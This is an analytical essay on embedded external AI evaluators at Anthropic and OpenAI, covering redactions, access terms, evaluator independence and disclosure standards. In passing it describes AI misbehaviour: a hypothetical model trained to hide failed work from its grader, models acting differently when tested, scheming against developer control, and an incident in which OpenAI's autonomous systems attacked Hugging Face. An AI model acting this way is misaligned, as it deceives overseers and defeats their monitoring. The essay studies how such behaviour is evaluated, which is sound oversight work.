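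Until a company approved its first non-public fact for release, it could leave silently for any reason, including an unfavourable private report. Suppose that each of four companies had a 10% chance of receiving a report bad enough to make it leave. The chance that at least one would leave is 34%, and if one did, the remaining companies would look safer as a group than the original four. All four companies named in the report stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. Dye described this kind of doubt about whether evidence exists, and METR seems to have accepted it to get companies to take part.

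Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR's rule has the same weakness as the reporting threshold in the capability-and-safeguard example, because ten omissions could each seem too minor to mention and still matter together. METR could have published a count of the redactions to give readers some idea of the total.

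The disclosure cost is easiest to see in what METR chose to leave out. In some cases it omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. This is almost exactly what the theory predicts, because an evaluator that cares about accuracy but faces a disclosure cost will drop the findings that would change readers' estimates least. Any careful writer drops weak claims, but METR describes doing so only for unflattering ones. If it kept equally weak flattering claims, the report would lean slightly in the companies' favour.

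METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. A company that looks bad in a comparison may refuse to take part next time, so leaving comparisons out makes the rest of the report easier to publish. But unravelling depends on companies benefiting when they set themselves apart. If readers can't tell which company monitors its agents best, that company gains little by letting METR disclose more, and the others can stay silent without much harm.

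### A year of reviews at Anthropic

METR has also reviewed a series of risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

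Another review shows how much information is lost when only the verdict is reported. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate, including a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

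Readers who learned only that METR agreed would have had a higher opinion of Anthropic's reasoning than METR had. METR published both its original review, which it recommends, and an updated one that accounts for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what the company first got wrong. They still can't see everything METR used. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an unpublished supplement from Anthropic, which included some results of the company's internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research.

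In the autumn of 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, each covering a different section. The first dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. An older agreement allowed Anthropic to veto this review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The second review, on automated research, appeared on 5 November alongside METR's own assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic could redact non-public information from both November documents, but METR could tell readers if it did.

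Anthropic thus redacted nothing under the agreement that gave it more power. Under the one that gave it less, it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its assessment, probably because METR had seen much more in the November review. The misalignment review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team also studied training metrics and forecasts for a future model. An evaluator that publishes all 10 facts it sees tells readers less than one that sees 100 and publishes 40, even though the second report looks far more heavily censored. A veto can also affect a report without being used, because reviewers who know about it may soften a draft before the company reads it.

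### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the November assessment at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR got more access than it expected. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

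METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The main evidence readers can examine is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Other ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the published numbers are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling of the rate. METR settled on a figure near two partly because of evidence that readers can't see.

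The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but says the report covers every redaction important to its conclusions. This tells readers much more than the Frontier Risk Report did about minor omissions, but not whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions.

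The missing analysis of bottlenecks is especially awkward, because bottlenecks help determine whether the acceleration can continue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Mowshowitz also reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to make public. That may be right, but METR found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous, so some of it may weaken the case.

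Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement gives those conclusions some support because he can see the redacted evidence, but he is not an outside reviewer.

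The argument that disclosure would help rivals is stronger for some of the redacted material. An account of a bottleneck and how researchers got around it might save a competitor months. A single figure for the yearly gain from better methods would reveal much less about how to achieve that gain, although it could suggest where to invest.

Six weeks before the November assessment appeared, Cotra wrote about METR's report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra said a careful reader's interpretation of that report would be about as good as Cotra's own. The assessment could not meet that standard, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

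Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. This left no finding to redact, so a statement limited to redactions would have missed the cancelled check. Readers know about it because METR reported it. In the earlier pilot, a company could have withdrawn entirely without any such mention.

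### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

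The public statement matched the company's best guess, but readers could take it to mean any figure between 1 and 2. A reader who thought each equally likely would have guessed 1.5. Grossman's sceptical buyer would have assumed that a company with a lower figure would have said so, and would have guessed almost 2, which was much closer to the private estimate. The laboratory experiments suggest that many readers are not so sceptical. The public wording also left out the company's doubt about whether the figure was above or below 2.

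Such doubt matters when a company has promised to act at a certain threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, whose colleagues carried out the assessment, read it alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR could publish this disagreement but not much of the evidence behind it, whereas a veto would have let Anthropic block both.

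Evidence too sensitive for the public may still be suitable for a legislature. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Legislators could then judge METR's conclusions and Anthropic's reason for the redactions. But a company that expects a subpoena might let evaluators collect less evidence, much as a duty to publish results can discourage testing.

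### Anthropic's other evaluators

When Anthropic explained its approach in October 2026, it named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It was also in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, and to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

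Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's part of the work, which includes trying to break models' safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are hard to meet together. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not need Anthropic's money, but it earns money helping businesses adopt AI and may want them to trust the models. METR takes no fee, but it can't evaluate the models without access that Anthropic controls.

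As in the earlier example, three evaluators could each see part of a danger. SecureBio might find that a model has dangerous biological knowledge, Faculty that its safeguards are weak, and METR that it behaves differently when it detects a test. METR's employee-like access could let it combine these findings, but only if that access includes the other two evaluators' findings.

### How independent METR is

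A reader of the Frontier Risk Report's summary commented that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR's own disclosures partly support this view. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that donations fund METR. But METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and all five have given it access and free use of their models. Losing a company's goodwill could therefore disrupt METR's research and engineering as well as its evaluations. In the November assessment, METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

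One member of the assessment team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who had no such conflict reviewed that person's work. A ban on fees doesn't address personal ties like this, which may be common because developers employ many of the field's specialists.

METR's rules for its staff make its official reports more important. Under its confidentiality policy, employees should not comment on developers using non-public information, or make sweeping statements about what no company can yet do, except in official communications. The rule is sensible, because even a denial can reveal what METR has seen. But if an official report leaves out an unflattering fact, the public is unlikely to hear it from the staff.

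The best evidence of METR's independence is what it has published. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, thought the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, and told readers the redactions left them too dependent on METR's judgement. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would probably have published none of this. Readers can't tell from the published criticisms how many others METR held back, but METR says it held back some in the four-company pilot.

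## Four evaluators inside OpenAI

METR could look at many kinds of evidence together at Anthropic, while OpenAI has divided the work among several evaluators. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will each study something different inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies how AI models work internally). This is the closest real example of several evaluators holding different parts of the evidence about one developer's models. The pilots have barely begun and there are no findings yet, so we can judge only their terms.

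### The promise and the principles

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR reported that the promise followed news of how OpenAI's autonomous AI systems had attacked Hugging Face.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

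*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI had published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to study and seven principles for their work. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a weakness that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify when an evaluator finds that OpenAI's own safety tests are poor, because that finding would help attackers much less.

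OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* adds protocols for the pilots, including a secure on-site workplace, a way to resolve disputes, and cooling-off periods for people with conflicts of interest. Security is a real concern because someone who can read training data and query unreleased models could leak valuable secrets, or a thief could use that person's access to steal them.

### The four agreements

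The table combines Apollo's and Transluce's statements about their terms with OpenAI's descriptions, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. A dash marks a term that is unconfirmed, though not necessarily secret.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | How well do OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? |
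| Access | In the first stage, selected models (some unreleased), training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | Model internals | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models (at least one internal-only) with their written reasoning, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Duration | Four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
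| Payment | – | – | –, but METR has not accepted funding from AI companies | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | – | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | – | One report, covering released models only |
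| Who receives the unredacted text | – | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; others – | – | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Within the run that OpenAI selected, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, so OpenAI can't prevent a finding by not requesting a test. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitors.

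Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This goes further than a redaction statement, because readers will also learn about evidence that Transluce asked for but never saw. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also has to approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

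Goodfire's role is different. OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to monitor and debug training, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well discover things the other three could not, such as internal signs that a model recognises it is being tested. But it has promised to publish what it learns, not to judge publicly whether a model is safe, so its findings would not amount to a fourth independent opinion on safety.

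### What employees may tell an evaluator

Documents rarely show what a company forgot to check. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She thought only two of the four evaluators were really allowed to talk to employees.

Apollo is one evaluator that can talk to OpenAI employees. OpenAI keeps a list of the employees it can talk to, and Apollo can ask to speak to others. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

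Attestation has some value because an employee may misremember or repeat a rumour, and a statement that the company stands behind is better evidence than an anonymous remark. But OpenAI can choose what to confirm, so readers have to interpret its refusals. Suppose that a fifth of what employees tell Apollo would embarrass OpenAI, and that OpenAI declines to confirm 80% of the embarrassing statements and 20% of the others, the latter to protect trade secrets. Half of all refusals would then concern something embarrassing, so a reported refusal would be a real warning, though not proof. If OpenAI refused to confirm anything, readers would learn nothing from its refusals.

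Employees have their own reasons to be careful. Before announcing the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out and has a settled view of such cases.

A company can't protect its secrets if each employee decides which outsiders may hear them, so OpenAI would have had a legitimate reason to act on a real leak. But even a justified dismissal could make the remaining staff reluctant to talk to evaluators, including METR, which is now one of the four working with the company.

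The approved list could help here, because employees on it know they are allowed to talk. It helps much less if an employee with a concern is not on the list. Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before hearing the details, and OpenAI would presumably learn who had come forward. That employee may say nothing, and readers would then see no redaction or refusal to indicate that anything was missing.

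### A conclusion that needs two reports

The four questions overlap, but some conclusions would need findings from more than one evaluator. One such conclusion is that a model could pass OpenAI's tests for deception and still have learned to deceive.

Suppose METR finds that the training run taught a model to hide failed work from the software that grades it, and Transluce finds that OpenAI's deception tests look only for lies told to users. Together, these findings mean that OpenAI's good test results are no evidence that the model has lost the habit. METR's finding alone might look manageable, since later training could remove the habit and OpenAI's tests could catch it if it survived. The gap Transluce found might seem minor if no model were known to deceive in other ways.

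METR might discover some of what Transluce would find, because OpenAI has asked METR to look for failures that existing tests missed. But METR will study one training run, while Transluce will review the scope and quality of the tests. Apollo could add a third finding, on whether the model hides failed work when OpenAI's staff use it.

Who could put the two findings together?

**The public** could do so only if the model were on sale, both reports identified it, and both described the deception precisely enough to show that the tests miss it. Because OpenAI's tests are not public, OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove the details of what they cover. Transluce might then be able to say only that the tests miss some important kinds of deception, and a reader of METR's report could not tell whether hiding failed work was one of them. If each half had an independent 70% chance of reaching the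 public in enough detail, there would be a 49% chance that both did.

The public is less likely to learn of the gap in the tests if OpenAI uses the model only internally, because Transluce isn't allowed to publish results on such models. Transluce could still reveal the gap if it found the same one using a released model, and it might be able to publish after OpenAI released the internal model. Under the sample contract OpenAI published in 2025, a model is non-public only if it is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. But that definition also covers individual versions of a model, and companies don't normally release the versions they save partway through training. If METR's agreement resembles the sample terms, much of what it learns from those versions could stay confidential for two years, and any trade secrets for longer.

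**The Safety and Security Committee** will have Transluce's half, because Transluce will give it the complete findings, including those on internal-only models. It is unclear whether METR, Apollo and Goodfire will also give it their unredacted reports. If METR does, the committee could draw the conclusion even when the public could not. Otherwise, it would have to rely on METR's public report or ask for the rest. Either way, someone on the committee would have to compare the two reports and notice that they fit together.

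**The evaluators** could combine the findings most easily, since METR and Transluce would understand each other's work immediately. But it is unclear whether they may share unpublished findings. The 2025 sample terms would have required OpenAI's consent, though the new agreements may be less restrictive. Without permission to share, each would have to wait for the other's public report, and Transluce would not see anything OpenAI had removed from METR's.

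OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication, may ask for redactions to Apollo's, and holds the underlying records from METR's training run, so it could draw the conclusion first. In the worst case, the model is internal-only, the committee doesn't receive METR's full report, and the evaluators don't share information with each other. Nobody outside the company could then draw the conclusion.

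### How independent the committee is

If the public can't see everything, the committee is the most promising place to combine the evidence. Transluce describes it as independent. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business.

The website *OpenAI Report Card*, run by critics of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026, is one of the two who don't. The nine have duties both to the Foundation's mission and to a company that aims to reward its investors. Members of a committee drawn from this board may therefore have mixed loyalties, even though they don't run the business day to day.

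The committee's members can still take an evaluator's side in a dispute over access or redactions, which OpenAI's managers might not want to do. Sending the committee the full findings is also much safer than publishing them. But the public would have to trust that the members had read the reports together and acted on what they found. That would be easier if the committee said publicly, in a short statement, whether the unredacted evidence supported OpenAI's safety claims.

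### Is the access deep enough?

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that the evaluators would have deep access to some of the most sensitive models and tools that its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time. In line with that expectation, OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details.

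Critics compare the pilots with Altman's promise. Von Arx objected that the evaluators had narrow scopes and that none of them could read Slack, where OpenAI's employees message each other. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, and accepts that the pilots may satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord. But he thinks they clearly fall short of what Altman promised, and notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention that promise.

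The critics are right about the wording, since few employees need a list of colleagues they may talk to. Whether the restrictions affect the findings depends on what each evaluator is trying to establish. Transluce may be able to judge a set of tests without reading anyone's messages. Apollo wants to know whether models have ever tried to undermine OpenAI's control during internal use, and staff may have discussed such an incident on Slack long before anyone wrote a formal report.

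In early December, Apollo and OpenAI began to disagree publicly about how much access Apollo would get. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had taken the assessment's full scope to be "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo".

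The two statements may conflict less than they seem to. The plan had two stages, and Chen was talking about initial access, while Meinke was talking about the whole assessment. OpenAI could have meant to give access to a small part of the training first and widen it later. But if Apollo had no firm commitment to the later access, it could reasonably have treated the initial offer as all it could count on. OpenAI and Apollo were still in talks when Faisal reported the dispute.

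The scope matters a good deal because of what Apollo set out to check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' control.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
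3. The model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
4. Monitoring would detect any reasoning about doing so.

If each of the four claims independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. Confirming the first claim alone would raise that to only 73%, and evidence from one part of one model's training could not fully confirm even that claim. Finding a claim to be false would be more informative, because one false claim is enough to undermine the developer's case. A narrow assessment can therefore reveal a problem but offer little reassurance. Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

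Staff time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Apollo planned to send six people for four months. If all of them worked full time, they would spend nearly four times as much staff time as METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took. Adding people would not let Apollo examine records it isn't allowed to see.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. However, Apollo had secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Being able to discuss those limits early was valuable, because the public learned from Meinke's complaint of a possible gap in the evidence before there was any report to redact.

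Speaking out may also have consequences for an evaluator. Chen said that OpenAI was disappointed by what he called an "attempt to influence decision making" during the talks. OpenAI may have had good reason to feel that Apollo was negotiating in public, but it still controls how much more Apollo will see. METR and Transluce both have further assessments to arrange with OpenAI, and they can infer from its response how it might react if they spoke out too.

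## Standards and laws on what evaluators may publish

Apollo and OpenAI could disagree about the scope of their pilot partly because no binding rule specifies what a developer must let an embedded evaluator see. When evaluators negotiate separately, a developer can offer each one only the minimum that evaluator will accept. Evaluators have responded by drafting shared minimum terms, while lawmakers have mostly placed duties on developers.

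### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators. Its founding members include Transluce, METR, SecureBio and RAND, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist that an evaluator can complete for each evaluation.

Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator financially or organisationally, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the other conditions. The evaluator must at least be able to make open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internals. It needs enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests, and it must control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented. An evaluation that the public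 can read only in the developer's summary seems to fail the condition on presenting results.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists three early adopters of AEF-1, all members of the forum. Transluce used it to evaluate how models respond to users' mental health problems, METR used it for the four-company Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio refers to it in its principles. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the EU, has endorsed key provisions.

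A shared standard such as AEF-1 makes it easier for evaluators to insist on good terms, because they can cite the standard instead of appearing difficult. But a developer can still hire an evaluator that doesn't follow it, much as a bond issuer can choose a more lenient rating agency.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the rules on conflicts of interest are full of loopholes. The checklist covers anyone on the evaluation who *simultaneously* works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "no" to the employment question, although one team member had discussed a job with the company. Readers learned of the talks because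 METR disclosed more than the question required.

AEF-1 also forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly forbid control by the developer's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. (Nothing in the public announcements shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.) An evaluator with ties to a rival may report evidence that a friendlier one would leave out, but it might also exaggerate weak evidence, and readers can allow for that only if they know about the tie.

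Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to pressure an evaluator. Losing that access is the main risk an evaluator like METR takes when it discloses findings, and a conflict-of-interest form can't remove that risk.

AEF-1 is also limited when several evaluators are involved. Adan and colleagues point out that it assesses whether a specific evaluation met minimum conditions. Five evaluations of one model could all meet them without anyone reading the five reports together. They also studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili for one exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model. A partner in that position can put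 its name on a joint report without being able to check the results.

### The open letter of September 2026

The forum published its letter on 18 September 2026, a few days after the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed at first, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the number is now above 200, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The letter sets out five minimum conditions, which go well beyond AEF-1 in addressing the problems that arise with several evaluators.

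**Several organisations.** The letter asks developers to embed evaluators from more than one organisation, across a range of risks, and to encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company staff. Evaluators can do this only if they know each other's conclusions, so a developer would have to relax any confidentiality terms that stop them from sharing. However, this condition is about disagreement, whereas the three evaluators in the earlier example had compatible findings and needed permission to combine them. The letter does not explicitly request that permission.

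**Publication.** The letter says evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, and to describe their access and the terms of their work. The developer may redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The time limit would stop a developer from delaying a report indefinitely, but it's unclear whether the redactions themselves would expire. The letter also doesn't name anyone to decide which interests are critical. Anthropic could probably have defended its November redactions to METR's assessment under these terms.

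Evaluators should have prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board and other privileged oversight bodies. Each evaluator could then reach someone able to read all the findings, but nobody would have to read them.

**Retaliation.** Developers should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions. The signatories ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after unfavorable findings. In the publication game described earlier, halving the loss from publishing without the full group would lower the confidence an evaluator needs that each colleague will publish from 60% to 43% in a group of two, but only from 88% to 81% in a group of five. Partial protection therefore helps a pair much more than a large group. It also helps less when evaluators fear losing access, because a developer can decline to invite them back without giving a reason.

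Embedded evaluators should have access similar to that of the developer's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. The evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. That condition could exclude a consulting firm that also helps clients use the developer's models, which raises a question about Accenture's role at Anthropic.

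Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce agreed to a pilot at OpenAI on weaker terms than the letter's. Accepting was reasonable, since the public learns more from a limited report than from none, but it shows that the letter's minimum is still a goal. Holding out for better terms is a coordination problem, because an evaluator that refuses alone may lose the work to another.

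### Redaction statements

Some right to redact is unavoidable, because even a complete disclosure should leave out instructions for causing harm, but there is disagreement over who decides what to redact. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reserved the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not to redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a proposal with such a right in its first draft has already failed on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

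Redaction statements make redaction decisions visible, but they don't settle who gets to make those decisions. METR included one in its November assessment, and Jurkovic and colleagues included one in their October review even though Anthropic had removed nothing from the review.

Statements that a report has no redactions help readers detect concealed redactions in other reports. Suppose that 30 of 100 reports contain an important redaction and that only 15 of the 30 disclose it. If the other 70 have no statement, a reader who sees a report without one can infer only an 18% chance (15 in 85) that something important is missing. If all 70 state that nothing is missing, the only reports without a statement are the 15 that conceal a redaction, and readers can identify every one of them. This unravelling requires evaluators to be free to make such statements. Under a general standard, a developer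 that forbade them would make its evaluators look as if they had something to hide, so the standard would put pressure on developers too.

### Reports that show their gaps

A redaction statement covers material that an evaluator saw but could not publish, so it may not reveal that nobody examined an important question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy by organising assessments around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify in public. If several evaluators worked from one list of claims, readers could see which claims each had tested and which nobody had. Cao and Sun's model of readers supports this design, because a visible gap protects people who wouldn't otherwise notice that a result was missing.

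The list has to cover the important claims, though. Apollo's principles concern scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developers, so they would not show whether anyone had tested for biological risks. A developer that wrote the list by itself could also leave out a claim it expected to fail. Apollo presents its principles as a minimal starting point, and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

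*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear ways to escalate a concern. If reports are due on fixed dates, readers can notice when one is missing and ask why, which they might never do if an evaluator publishes at irregular intervals.

Combining reports also requires evaluators to describe their work in compatible ways. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that evaluators specify the model's exact version and settings, and whether a test represents an ordinary user, an expert or an attacker. Without these details, a reader might combine a dangerous skill found in one version with a weak safeguard found in another and infer a danger that neither version has. The department also suggests that evaluators report how they scored answers and how much people checked any automatic scoring.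 It favours templates but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming.

Some of the evidence needed to combine findings is too dangerous to publish. The guidance suggests that evaluators send methods of defeating safeguards securely to trusted parties, such as the developer or members of the international network of government institutes that includes Canada's. An institute that received such material from every evaluator could look for dangers that arise from combining it. But the guidance is voluntary, so evaluators don't have to send anything and an institute doesn't have to read everything it receives.

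### The European Union

The EU comes closest to giving one outside body complete safety information about a model. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and these companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta declined.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. They send the AI Office a report on the model, including any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outsider took part, they must explain why. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that they must also keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years. The public receives at most summaries, from which companies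 can remove sensitive material.

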